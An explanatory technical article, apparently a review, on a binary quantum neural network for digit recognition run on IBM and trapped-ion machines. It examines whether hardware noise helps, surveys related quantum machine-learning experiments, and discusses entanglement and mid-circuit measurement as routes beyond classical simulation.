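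The team suggests that the recognition rate on IBM's machine fell because its measurement errors had already reached or passed the level at which noise helps. That fits the one-qubit tests on both machines if the recognition rate rises and then falls as errors increase, with the ion machine starting on the rising side and IBM's near or beyond the peak.

The two-qubit pairs are harder to fit into this account. The team writes that the ions' rate "shot up over 40%" after one pair, which could mean that it rose to more than 40% or by more than 40 percentage points. If the laser-driven ions in this test started near the 10% measured with microwaves, the rate rose to just above 40% or just above 50%, so the practical difference is small. A relative increase of 40%, from 10% to 14%, seems too small to be described as "shot up".

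Either reading implies that the operations were rather inaccurate. If the ions represented the neurons two at a time, one gate pair after each layer would add 48 two-qubit operations to a shot. At the error rate of Quantinuum's Helios, these would disturb only about 4% of shots, far too few to explain such a rise. An imperfectly cancelled two-qubit operation can also leave two qubits entangled, so that both neurons flip together.

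After five pairs, the ions' rate fell to 10%, which the team calls random. The microwave-driven ion gave the same rate with no added noise, when the network was almost undisturbed. As the discussion of very large *a* showed, random neurons do not have to produce each digit equally often. To show that the ions' answers were random guesses, the team would need to report how often each of the ten digits appeared.

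IBM's rate rose slightly with two-qubit pairs, and Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues acknowledge that this fits neither their intuition nor their simulations. The rise also weakens their explanation of the one-qubit results. If IBM's hardware was already too noisy for this image, two-qubit operations, which are usually less accurate, should have lowered the rate further.

The kind of error may matter more than the amount. Two-qubit operations usually take longer than single-qubit ones, which gives a transmon more time to fall from state 1 to state 0. If every qubit in the last hidden layer fell to 0, all 16 activations would be +1 and the network would give the same digit for every image. A drift toward 0 could favour the right digit for one No-Yes image and a wrong digit for another. The rise may also be due to chance, and the team would have to repeat the test with more images to find out.

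### Could the errors be useful?

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues suggest that a noisy network could flag ambiguous images. If repeated shots of an image give different digits at *a* = 0, the answer depends on errors in a few neurons, and a person might want to check it. The suggestion is sensible, but how well it works depends on the machine. IBM's machine gave the right digit for image 6929 in 50% of shots, so ten shots would almost certainly disagree. The ion machine's rate was 10%, so all ten shots would miss the right digit about 35% of the time. If they all gave the usual wrong digit, the method would not flag the image.

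The method would also miss images that the network misclassifies so strongly that hardware errors don't change the answer. Judging its value requires knowing how many mistakes it catches and how many correct answers it flags. The team could start with the ten shots it took at *a* = 0 for each of the 55 random images on IBM hardware, but it reports only the results of the votes.

An ordinary computer can flag ambiguous images more simply than a quantum machine can. After a single run, the gap between the two highest scores gives some idea of how close the decision was. A program can also flip neurons at random, at whatever rate best separates ambiguous images from clear ones. A quantum machine's error rate changes with its calibration, so it might flag an image one day and pass the same image the next.

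The second proposed use is to compare the noise of different machines. The team expects the recognition rate at *a* = 0 to rise more on devices with more measurement errors, but it calls the comparison "loose". The rates of 50% on IBM's machine and 10% on the ion machine fit that expectation. But if the team took only ten shots on each machine and both had a true rate of 30%, a gap of at least 40 percentage points would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

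Added noise can raise or lower the recognition rate, so two machines with the same rate could have very different error levels. This is the main difficulty, and more shots would not remove it. The rate also depends on which neurons fail and on the weights connecting them to the digits.

The individual measurements would give a far more direct comparison than the final digit, which reduces them all to one answer. At *a* = 0, an ordinary computer can calculate what each neuron should output from the results that the previous layer actually returned. Every shot therefore contains 48 checks, which show how often each qubit fails and whether it fails more often from state 0 or state 1. Counting these failures would be a reasonable test of rotations and readout, but it would not need a trained neural network.

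### Evidence that noise can help a network

Linke told UMD Physics that the imprecision of today's machines, "if it's not too large, can further boost the neural net performance". There is good evidence for similar claims in machine learning, though most of it concerns noise during training.

The classical result comes from a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop, which the Maryland team cites. *PN-QNN* (2026), a paper on networks that compute with light, sums up the finding: under mild assumptions, training with noise is equivalent to adding a penalty that favours smooth functions. The reason is clearest for a network with one input *x*, output *f*(*x*) and correct answer *y*. If training adds random noise with average zero and standard deviation σ to the input, the average squared error becomes approximately

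[*f*(*x*) − *y*]² + σ²[*f*′(*x*)]²,

leaving out a term that is small when the network already fits the data well. The second part grows with the slope *f*′(*x*). With σ = 0.1, a slope of 2 adds 0.04 to the error and a slope of 10 adds 1. Gradient descent therefore avoids steep functions, which often result from fitting accidents in the training data.

This calculation assumes that the function is smooth and that noise is present while the weights can still change. The sign rule in the Maryland network is not smooth, and the network's weights were already final when the hardware errors occurred, so the errors could not act as a penalty.

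Yang, Xie and Xu (2025) extended the idea to quantum networks in *Stability and Generalization of Quantum Neural Networks*. They derived upper limits on how much worse such networks do on new data than on their training data, and pointed to potential benefits of quantum noise. However, noise can also make a network worse on the training data, so a smaller gap alone does not guarantee better performance on new data.

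Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *A Theory of Finite-Noise Optima and Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning*. They simulated a four-qubit circuit that predicted the progress of diabetes from two clinical measurements, using data from 442 patients. For each noise level, they trained and tested the circuit under the same noise. As noise increased, the error on the training data generally rose, while the error on new data first fell and then rose. This happened with all four kinds of noise they tried.

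Their explanation starts from the number of errors in a run. Suppose a run has *m* errors with probability *p*ₘ. Zhang and colleagues add up the squares of these probabilities,

*s*₂ = Σₘ *p*ₘ²,

and predict that the gap between training and test error shrinks in proportion to the total. Without noise, every run has zero errors and *s*₂ is 1. With an average of one error per run, *s*₂ is about 0.31, and with ten it is about 0.09. The circuit then behaves like an average over many slightly different circuits, which leaves it less freedom to fit accidents in the data. Noise also weakens the useful signal, so past a certain point the losses outweigh the gain.

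The predicted gap also shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so with enough data there may be nothing for noise to improve. This matters for the 16-neuron network, which may have learned from the full MNIST training set. Zhang and colleagues also added random disturbances to the circuit's parameters during training. This helped when the existing noise was below the best level but could not undo noise that was already too strong. The Maryland team explains its one-qubit gate-pair results similarly, although its network never trained under the noise.

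Even when noise is present in training, it helps only some quantum networks. In *Rethinking Noise in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained 55 simulated networks to predict a property of molecules. The networks had the same design but different random starting values. At each network's best noise level, 36.4% of the networks improved by more than 2%, 14.5% got worse by more than 2%, and the rest changed by 2% or less. The weakest networks tended to improve the most.

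These figures probably overstate how much noise helps. Zhu and colleagues compared one noiseless result for each network with the best of its results at several noise levels, and the best of several tries tends to look better by chance. A network that happened to do badly without noise would also tend to improve on another try, whether or not noise helped. The simulation shrank the network's output by a set fraction and added a random number, rather than following errors through the circuit. The study shares three authors with the one by Zhang and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

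In one check, they trained weights with noise and then tested them without it. The advantage remained in one example, so the noise had led to better weights. It shrank in three others, which suggests that those weights had adapted to noise and worked best with it. The simulated training for the Maryland experiment probably included no hardware errors, in which case neither explanation applies to its hardware runs.

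Errors during use could help a little by imitating measurement randomness. When a misreading disturbs the next layer, neurons with small preactivations are the most likely to flip, so they have less influence over repeated shots. But the misread neuron may have had a strong and reliable preactivation, and that information is lost. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues accept that the benefits they saw during use "may be accidental or task-specific". They expect a more systematic advantage from training with small amounts of physical noise.

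The closest evidence for that expectation comes from the weak-measurement version that Barney and colleagues simulated in 2025, whose errors resemble misreadings. When trained with those errors present, it outperformed the deterministic network, though on a small set of images. For the 16-neuron network, the team could measure how often each qubit fails, include those failures in the simulated training, and compare the new weights with the old ones on the same hardware.

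## Other neural networks that have run on quantum hardware

*Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* acknowledges that a few quantum neural networks had already run on real machines. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study to compare different hardware implementations on image classification. UMD Physics goes further and calls running neural networks on quantum computers "unexplored territory".

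*QuClassi* (2021) describes a network that tells pairs of MNIST digits apart. On the digits 3 and 6, it was right 80% of the time on an ion machine from IonQ and 72% of the time on IBM's superconducting Cairo machine, against an ideal accuracy of 97.8%. The paper attributes the difference between the machines to how their qubits are connected. Any two of IonQ's ions can interact directly, but IBM's chip needed 21 two-qubit operations to make up for missing links.

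Three months before the Maryland preprint appeared, *Quantum Image Classification* (Gharibyan, Karapetyan and colleagues, April 2025) reported tests on two Quantinuum ion machines and two IBM chips. The networks sorted photographs of roads into clear and snowy. The researchers ran up to 100 images per network on IBM's chips but only one on the ion machines, where time cost more, and they call the two sets of results difficult to compare. The Maryland comparison has the same weakness, since the ions processed only one or two images. The Maryland experiment was new in running a single network that recognizes the ten digits on both IBM's chips and ions with two kinds of control, and in including a setting at which the ideal network is an ordinary one.

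### Circuits with adjustable gates

The BQNN is an unusual quantum neural network. Mathur, Barkoutsos and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, define the term as a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters that an ordinary computer tunes using feedback from the results. Such a circuit typically classifies an image in four steps:

1. An ordinary computer reduces the image to a few numbers, and each number sets the angle of one qubit's rotation.
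2. The quantum machine applies layers of further rotations and two-qubit gates, whose angles come from training. The two-qubit gates entangle the qubits.
3. The machine measures the qubits at the end. It repeats the circuit many times and averages each qubit's results, counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. With 64 ones in 256 shots, the average is 0.5.
4. An ordinary computer turns these averages into a score for each label.

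One two-qubit gate, the reconfigurable beam splitter, appears in several of these networks. It does nothing to two qubits that are both in state 0 or both in state 1. If the first is in 0 and the second in 1, a joint state written |01⟩, the gate produces

cos θ|01⟩ + sin θ|10⟩.

At θ = 0, nothing changes. At θ = 45°, each qubit on its own gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results are always opposite. The qubits are entangled, and two separate coin tosses would not reproduce their results.

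In an adjustable circuit, unlike in the BQNN, some of the trained numbers are themselves gate angles, and superpositions pass from one layer to the next. The circuit's size and structure determine whether an ordinary computer can simulate it.

Training also works differently. An average over many shots changes smoothly with the angles, so there is no need for the straight-through estimator. For a simple rotation, the slope of an average *f* is

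½[*f*(θ + 90°) − *f*(θ − 90°)].

This is the parameter-shift rule. If a qubit starts in state 0 and is rotated by θ, its average is cos θ, and the rule correctly gives the slope as −sin θ. The drawback is that each angle needs two extra circuits for every update, and the machine must repeat each circuit many times. An ordinary computer gets all the slopes of an ordinary network from one backward pass. Many teams therefore train in simulation, as the Maryland team did.

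### Experiments from 2019 to 2024

Linke had already helped train a circuit directly on a Maryland ion machine. In *Training of Quantum Circuits on a Hybrid Quantum Computer*, Zhu, Linke and colleagues (2018) used four ions to generate two-by-two-pixel images, with one qubit per pixel. The circuit was trained to produce the six patterns made of whole rows or whole columns equally often, and never the other ten. After each round, an ordinary computer compared the measured frequencies with the target and proposed new angles for the circuit's gates.

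Fourteen angles were enough when every pair of qubits could interact, but the circuit needed 26 when only one central qubit could interact with the other three. With 26 angles, particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts many trial settings of the angles together, failed even after 1,400 circuits, or nearly a day of machine time. Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial using a model of the cost function built from earlier results, succeeded.

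The journal version appeared in October 2019. *Hybrid Device among First to Meld Quantum and Conventional Computing* (2019), from the Joint Quantum Institute (JQI) at Maryland, presented it as one of the first demonstrations of quantum hardware working with conventional computing. JQI also published the original version of the 2026 article that calls the area unexplored.

IonQ and the carmaker Hyundai reported work on recognizing road signs in 2023. In *Machine Learning for Image Classification on a Trapped Ion Quantum Computer*, Iaconis, Johri and colleagues trained a complete model on up to eight ion qubits and used 16 qubits to sort images into up to ten categories. Their conference abstract gives no accuracy figures. According to IonQ's *Learn Quantum*, the eight-qubit version needed fewer input parameters than comparable classical approaches. Having fewer parameters would not by itself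 make it more accurate, faster or cheaper.

In an earlier experiment that also used ions, Zalivako, Gircha and colleagues (2024) separated handwritten 0s from 1s with two or four qubits, again to benchmark a machine (*Supervised binary classification of small-scale digit images and weighted graphs*). Their method, which was not a neural network, measured how similar pairs of images were and left the classification to an ordinary program. Every image was classified correctly, but there were only six training images and four test images, and the team had chosen them so that a perfect score was possible.

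The Maryland paper cites *Quantum Vision Transformers*, a 2022 paper by Cherrat, Kerenidis and colleagues that was published in the journal *Quantum* in 2024. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the interpretation of the others. Cherrat and colleagues trained quantum versions in simulation, then ran them on two IBM machines to sort 400 retinal photographs into five classes. An ordinary transformer classified 55.75% of the images correctly, and the best quantum version, which used five qubits, classified 55% correctly on the hardware. With 400 images, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show that either was better.

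A six-qubit version scored 56.5% in an ideal calculation but 45.75% on the hardware, a larger drop than chance would explain. Larger circuits gave no meaningful results. The hardware results already include a correction for some errors. Beam-splitter gates never change the number of qubits in state 1, so the team could discard any shot with the wrong number of 1s. The Maryland network can't use this check because its number of 1s isn't fixed.

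### Image classification in 2025 and 2026

Gharibyan and colleagues used up to 72 qubits on IBM's hardware. They divided each picture into six blocks and gave each block its own 12-qubit circuit. No gate linked the blocks, so a 12-qubit machine could have processed them one after another.

On IBM's Fez chip, they tested versions of this network that all reached 99% accuracy in simulation. A version with 276 two-qubit gates was 93% accurate on the chip, and one with 3,060 was 68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The decline is not surprising given the chip's error rate. The longest circuit had about 510 two-qubit gates per block, and at the median error rate of 0.3% per gate, a block would run without a two-qubit error in only 22% of shots. At the error rate of Quantinuum's Helios, that would rise to 67%.

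The team also simulated quantum and ordinary networks on a harder, four-class version of the task, without running them on quantum hardware. An ordinary network with 297 parameters got 92% right, while a quantum one with 308 got 82%. The best quantum network reached 94% with 3,652 parameters, and the best ordinary one reached 97% with 1,994.

*Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to the Maryland experiment. The team classified all ten MNIST digits on an IBM Eagle chip, using 12 entangled qubits. An ordinary computer first reduces each image to 12 numbers, one per qubit. The model has 9,550 ordinary parameters and only 15 trained angles in the quantum circuit, so here too the ordinary computer does most of the arithmetic.

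For comparison, Park and colleagues replaced the circuit with a simple activation function that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They trained each network on 350 images and tested it on 75, and repeated this with three different selections of images:

| Network | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.2% |
| Quantum network in simulation | 79.1% |
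| Quantum network on the chip | 73.8% |
| Quantum network on the chip, after some training there | 76.9% |

The small training set makes these rates a poor guide to what either network could achieve, but the comparison within the table is fair. The ordinary network's lead over the simulated quantum one is small enough to be due to chance. Running on hardware lowered the quantum network's accuracy by another 5.3 percentage points, or four images. Park and colleagues found no accuracy advantage from the quantum part.

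They also found no measurable benefit from training on the chip, and recommended training in simulation and using the hardware only for inference. But their trial ran just two search steps on the chip, too few to rule out a benefit from longer training.

A method for saving time may be more useful to the Maryland team. Classifying the 75 images took 5,225 seconds, or about 70 seconds per image, and most of that was overhead from submitting jobs. Running four copies of the circuit side by side on 48 qubits cut the time to 1,388 seconds without a measurable change in average accuracy. The Maryland network would suit this method well because its qubits need no links to one another.

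Park and colleagues list other runs on IBM machines in which accuracy dropped as the number of classes grew. One network classified 96% of MNIST digits correctly with two classes and 55% with four. Another was about 40% accurate on the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since random guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten.

Two other experiments from 2026 depart further from the usual design. In *Quantum neural network equipped with backpropagation on a qudit processor*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used more than two energy levels of a trapped calcium ion, which gives the network more states than a qubit would. They trained it partly on the quantum hardware and reached 95.7% accuracy on test images.

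*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Recognizing Quantum Phases* (2026) describes a network that classifies quantum states instead of images. Running on a 17-qubit superconducting processor, it identifies whether a state has topological order, a kind of order that shows only in the joint state of many qubits. With ten shots per state, it was right more than 99% of the time. In a companion simulation, the hybrid network needed fewer measurements than an ordinary network that learned from randomly chosen measurements of each qubit. The quantum part has a clearer purpose here than in digit recognition, because the input is already quantum and measuring it first would lose information.

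### Training on IonQ's Forte Enterprise

Mathur and colleagues, three of whom work at IonQ, addressed the cost of training on hardware. They tested their approach by filling gaps in the records of intensive-care patients. They removed 30% of the entries at random from MIMIC-III, a public database. A hybrid network filled the gaps in the column most useful for prediction, and an ordinary method called MissForest filled the rest. A separate program then used the completed records to predict which patients survived.

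The hybrid network has ordinary layers on both sides of a quantum layer with 16 or 32 qubits. In the quantum layer, the machine first entangles the qubits in groups of four and rotates each by an angle that depends on the patient's data. It then applies beam-splitter gates in a "butterfly" pattern, which Cherrat and colleagues had used in their simulations. Each step pairs the qubits differently, so after four steps each of 16 qubits can influence every other. This takes 32 gates, while linking every pair directly would take 120.

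For beam-splitter gates, the parameter-shift rule needs four extra circuits per angle. Mathur and colleagues save most of them by shifting all the angles in a step at once:

| Qubits | Angles | Circuits when shifting one angle at a time | Circuits when shifting a whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| 16 | 32 | 128 | 16 |
| 32 | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| 128 | 448 | 1,792 | 28 |

The reason this works is easiest to see in the last step, where each gate acts on its own pair of qubits. A qubit's average therefore depends on only one of the angles in that step, so the machine can shift all the angles together and read the effect of each from its own pair.

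The paper's own derivation is less convincing because it assumes that the machine measures whether the total number of 1s is even or odd. Beam-splitter gates never change that number, so the result would not depend on the angles and every slope would be zero. Averaging each qubit separately avoids this problem, and the next layer presumably needs those averages as inputs anyway.

The team first trained two eight-qubit circuits in simulation and fixed their 24 angles. They then used the ion machine to train only the eight angles that join the two circuits. For these eight, the shortcut reduces the number of circuits needed for each input from 32 to four. The 32-qubit network was trained entirely in simulation.

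The score in the next table is the AUC, the chance that the prediction program ranks a randomly chosen patient from one outcome group above one from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column shows the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs.

| Method of filling the gaps | Average AUC | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps to fill | 0.7606 | 0.0016 |
| Deep MICE, an ordinary neural network | 0.7176 | 0.0041 |
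| Hybrid with 16 qubits | 0.7147 | 0.0108 |
| MICE, a linear method | 0.7143 | 0.0006 |
| Hybrid with 32 qubits | 0.7132 | 0.0161 |
| MissForest | 0.7127 | 0.0018 |
| Column average | 0.7020 | 0.0007 |

Mathur and colleagues write that the 16-qubit models match Deep MICE with consistently lower variance. The averages are close, but the table contradicts the claim about variance. The 16-qubit hybrid varied more than twice as much as Deep MICE, and the 32-qubit one almost four times as much. The hybrid did vary less than an ordinary network whose middle layers also had a width of only 16, but that network is a weaker baseline because the team's own tests had found that a width of 128 worked best.

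The quantum layer also contributed little. MissForest filled all the other columns, so the layer's entire gain was the hybrid's lead of 0.002 over MissForest alone, which is less than a fifth of the variation between runs.

The main result is that training the last step on the ion machine gave scores similar to those from training it in simulation, with no statistically significant loss. This is an advance on training every angle in simulation, although the overall effect was so small that the score is a poor measure of how well the quantum layer had learned. For inference, the team then simulated the 16-qubit network and ran only the 32-qubit network on the hardware, so neither network was both trained and used on the ions.

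### Machine size and the comparison with ordinary networks

Forte Enterprise has up to 36 qubits, but Mathur and colleagues limited training to 16 for reliability. Quantinuum's H2, one of the machines in the road-scene tests, has 56 qubits. Helios has 98, enough for three of the 32-qubit circuits side by side or for one layer of six copies of the Maryland network. The results from IBM's chips suggest that errors in two-qubit gates limit these networks well before the number of qubits does.

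The table compares the Maryland network with five of the others.

| Network | Qubits | Entanglement | Place of training | Task | Ordinary baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland BQNN | 1 or 2 ions; 16 on IBM | None | Simulation | Ten digits | The same network at *a* = 0 |
| Zhu, Linke and colleagues | 4 ions | Yes | Ion machine | Generating four-pixel patterns | None |
| Cherrat and colleagues | 4 to 6 on IBM | Yes | Simulation | Retinal images, five classes | Similar at best |
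| Gharibyan and colleagues | 10 to 56 ions; 12 to 72 on IBM | Within blocks in the largest | Simulation | Clear or snowy roads | Better, in a simulated four-class test |
| Park and colleagues | 12 on IBM | Yes | Simulation, plus a short trial on the chip | Ten digits | Better than the hardware result |
| Mathur and colleagues | 16 and 32 ions | Yes | Simulation; last step of the 16-qubit network on ions | Gaps in patient records | Similar average, less variation |

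## What it would take to go beyond ordinary computers

An ordinary computer can do everything the Maryland network does, and making the layers wider would not change that. To go beyond that, the network would first need entanglement that persists from one layer to the next. Galitski's group has designed such a network and trained it in simulation. Entanglement alone is not enough, because some highly entangled circuits are easy to simulate, and a circuit that is hard to simulate may be useless for learning.

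### Why wider layers do not help

Since no operation links the BQNN's qubits, one angle per neuron describes a layer, and a biased coin can replace each qubit. The cost of simulating the network therefore grows only with the number of neurons and weights. With 784 pixels, three hidden layers of width *w* and ten output scores, one shot takes

784*w* + 2*w*² + 10*w*

multiplications and 3*w* random numbers. For layers of 10,000 neurons, that is about 208 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The real experiment needs the same multiplications and spares the ordinary computer only the coin tosses, so a quantum machine could never save much work on this network.

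Describing a general entangled state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s, so each added qubit doubles the number. Fifty qubits require about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ coefficients, which would fill about 18 petabytes of memory at 16 bytes each.

The most direct method requires these resources because it stores every coefficient. Many entangled states have a much shorter description. For example, 50 qubits in an equal superposition of "all 0" and "all 1" are entangled, but only two of their coefficients are nonzero. A network is hard to simulate only if its state is entangled and has no such short description.

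### The argument for partial measurement

*Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* concludes that a quantum neural network could escape simulation by an ordinary computer only if its circuit entangles qubits, measures some of them partway through, and uses the results to choose the next gates. Without measurement, the circuit is linear, and a neural network needs non-linearity. Measuring every qubit in every layer makes the network non-linear but destroys the entanglement, so an ordinary computer can always simulate it.

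The claim about complete measurement is true of simple layers like those of the BQNN, but not of all layers. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 and 2024 in which quantum computers outperformed ordinary ones on specialised tasks. Those machines applied many rounds of entangling gates and measured all the qubits only at the end. If each layer contained a circuit that long, the network's results could be hard to reproduce on an ordinary computer, even though no entanglement passed from one layer to the next.

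The claim about linearity depends on how the data enter the circuit. Quantum gates act linearly on the state, so a gate applied to α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ gives α times its output for |0⟩ plus β times its output for |1⟩. If an image is stored in the coefficients, the gates can only transform it linearly. But if the image sets the angles of the gates, the state need not depend on it linearly. For example, a qubit rotated by an angle *x* from state 0 has an average measurement result of cos *x*, which is not linear in *x*.

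### Entering the data more than once

*Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier* (Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier based on this fact. It needs only one qubit and no measurement until the end. The circuit enters the same data repeatedly, alternating between rotations that depend on the data and rotations with trained angles.

Suppose a qubit turns by *x*, then by a trained angle φ about the vertical axis of the arrow picture, and then by *x* again about the first axis. Its average result is

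cos²*x* − cos φ sin²*x* = ½(1 − cos φ) + ½(1 + cos φ) cos 2*x*.

The second upload adds a term that varies twice as fast with the data, and the trained angle sets that term's strength. *Overcoming Fourier Locking in Quantum Data Re-uploading Classifiers via Spectral Homotopy* (2026) explains that, in general, such circuits compute a Fourier series, a sum of waves with different frequencies, and that each re-upload makes more frequencies available. According to Pérez-Salinas and colleagues, a single qubit with enough uploads can in principle reproduce any continuous function of the data, as can an ordinary network with one sufficiently large hidden layer.

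A neural network can therefore respond non-linearly to an image without mid-circuit measurement. This weakens the Maryland team's argument that partial measurement is the only way forward, but a non-linear response alone does not provide a quantum advantage. An ordinary computer can simulate one qubit by tracking two coefficients, no matter how many times the data are entered. Entering one MNIST image would take 262 rotations, since each rotation takes only three numbers. A re-uploading circuit needs many entangled qubits to be hard to simulate, and it could have them without mid-circuit measurement.

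Operations partway through the circuit matter more when the input is a quantum state. A program can read a list of pixels repeatedly, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. *Re-uploading quantum data* (Cha, Park and Lee, 2026) gets around this by using many copies prepared in advance. One extra qubit interacts with a copy, then the machine resets the qubits that held the copy and loads the next one into them. With enough copies and layers, this circuit can approximate any bounded continuous function of the input state.

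### The Measurement-Induced Quantum Neural Network

In March 2026, Galitski's group presented a design with partial measurement, the Measurement-Induced Quantum Neural Network (MINN). Its qubits form a row, and its two-qubit gates form a brick-wall pattern. In odd layers the gates link qubits 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. In even layers they link 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, while the first and last qubits wait. The network runs as follows:

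1. All qubits start in state 0, and the first layer of gates entangles neighbouring pairs.
2. The machine measures some of the qubits. The share it measures is called the monitoring rate.
3. An ordinary computer uses the results, together with trained weights and biases, to set the angles of the next layer's gates. A bias is a trained constant added to a weighted sum.
4. The next layer acts on the whole row, including the unmeasured qubits, which may still be entangled. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

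Unlike in the BQNN, the angles control entangling gates, so independent coin tosses can no longer stand in for the qubits.

The group expects that an ordinary computer could not efficiently simulate a MINN with general gates. To test the idea on an ordinary computer, it therefore used matchgates, a restricted kind of gate that mixes the patterns 00 and 11 with each other and, separately, 01 and 10. The beam-splitter gate in the networks of Cherrat and Mathur is a special case of a matchgate. Each matchgate has six angles, so in a row of 16 qubits, an odd layer has 48 angles and an even layer has 42.

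Matchgates can entangle many qubits, but they allow a shortcut. As long as they link only neighbours in a row and every measurement simply asks for 0 or 1, a table with 2*n* rows and 2*n* columns describes the state of *n* qubits exactly. Half the table mirrors the other half with the sign reversed, which leaves *n*(2*n* − 1) independent numbers:

| Qubits | Numbers for a BQNN layer | Numbers for a matchgate MINN | Coefficients of a general state |
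|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 496 | 65,536 |
| 50 | 50 | 4,950 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 512 | 512 | 523,776 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

Training also had to change, since Barney had found the straight-through estimator ineffective for circuits with entangling gates. The MINN uses a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries random actions and makes the successful ones more likely. Let τ be the full list of measurement results in one shot and *p*(τ) its probability. If an angle θ affects the cost only through those results, then

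slope of the average cost = average of [cost × slope of log *p*(τ)].

For example, suppose a single qubit starts in state 0 and turns by θ, and the cost is 1 if the result is 1 and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is sin²(θ/2), and the slope of its logarithm is 1/tan(θ/2). At θ = 60°, a quarter of the shots give a 1 and contribute 1.73 each, while the rest contribute nothing. The average is 0.43 per radian, which is the slope of sin²(θ/2) at that angle. Unlike the straight-through estimator, this method is right on average, but individual shots vary a lot, so a reliable slope can take many shots.

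The group used the matchgate version to minimise continuous functions, classify images and search for the lowest-energy arrangement of spins in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, where every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. The group reported that the network trained effectively and performed well over a broad range of monitoring rates.

These results show that a network with partial measurement can learn. They cannot show an advantage over ordinary computers, because they come from simulations that an ordinary computer ran efficiently. The network learns at a broad range of monitoring rates, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to build it but raises the question of how much the entanglement contributes, since changing the monitoring rate should change the amount of entanglement considerably.

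Training a general MINN would be harder. The simulation gives the probability of every measurement result, which the method needs to calculate the slope of log *p*(τ). A quantum machine returns only the results. Deshpande, Hinsche and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic parameterized quantum circuits*, note that a version of the parameter-shift rule could give the slopes for circuits with measurement and feedback, under some assumptions about the gates.

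### How often the machine can measure

The monitoring rate affects how hard a network is to simulate, because entangling gates spread entanglement along the row and measurements remove it. To measure entanglement, physicists cut the row into two parts, A and B, and write the joint state as a sum of matched terms, each pairing one state of A with one state of B. If the terms have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the entanglement entropy in bits is

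*S* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

Two unentangled parts need only one term, so *S* is 0. A beam-splitter gate can put two qubits into an equal superposition of 01 and 10, which needs two terms with probability ½ each, so *S* is 1.

*S* grows in proportion to the number of qubits in A if measurements are rare (a volume law), but levels off at a value that doesn't depend on the length of the row if they are frequent (an area law). The change between the two is the measurement-induced phase transition. *Demons on a Budget* (2026) puts it at a measurement rate of about 0.16 for brick-wall circuits of random Clifford gates, a standard set of quantum gates. The BQNN's measurement rate is 1.

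*Efficient sampling of noisy shallow circuits via monitored unraveling* (2023) explains that, for a row of qubits, this is also a transition in how hard the state is to simulate. An ordinary computer can store the state as a chain of tables, one per qubit, whose width grows roughly as 2^*S*. An entropy of 3 bits requires a width of about 8, while an entropy of 25 bits at the middle of a 100-qubit row requires a width of more than 30 million there. An ordinary computer could therefore simulate a MINN that measures too many of its qubits, even though the MINN's gates entangle them.

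Measuring less often doesn't guarantee that a circuit will be hard to simulate on an ordinary computer either. Clifford circuits are easy to simulate at any measurement rate. *Random Quantum Circuits* (2022) notes that this is why researchers have such precise results for them. The figure of 0.16 is for random gates, but the gates of a MINN are trained and depend on earlier results, so its transition could occur at a different measurement rate. Training might also settle on gates that produce little entanglement.

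Low measurement rates may even conflict with learning. In the volume-law phase, the circuit acts like an error-correcting code and hides some information about its starting state from later measurements, for a time that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A neural network's answer has to be read out through measurements, so if the circuit hides what it has computed about the image in the same way, the ordinary computer will receive little useful information. Trained gates might avoid this problem, but experiments with random gates cannot show whether they do.

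*Measurement-induced entanglement and teleportation on a noisy quantum processor* (2023) reports both kinds of behaviour on real hardware. But checking the entanglement of a large network would be difficult. Yu, Hu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Post-Selection-Free Decoding of Measurement-Induced Area-Law Phases via Neural Networks* that estimating the entropy takes several copies of the same state, and two shots produce the same state only if all their mid-circuit results agree. With 30 measurements at even odds, a second shot repeats the first about once in a billion tries. The MINN can classify images without this check because each shot gives a usable answer, but the team would find it hard to prove that the hardware had reached the strongly entangled phase.

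### Circuits that can be trained are often easy to simulate

A network that is hard to simulate also has to be trainable. In many entangling circuits with random starting angles, the slopes of the loss function shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem called a barren plateau. For example, if the typical slope halves with every two extra qubits, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 50 qubits, and distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 10¹⁵ shots.

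Measurement with feedback can prevent this. Deshpande and colleagues studied close relatives of the MINN in which a result of 1 triggers an extra gate on the measured qubit. They looked at how much the cost varies between random settings of the circuit, since a nearly constant cost means a flat landscape. For a cost that depends on one output qubit and for fully random two-qubit gates, the variance is at least

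(1/5)^(*f* + 1),

where *f* is the number of entangling gates between that qubit and the nearest earlier feedback operation. With *f* = 2, the bound is 1/125, no matter how many qubits the circuit has.

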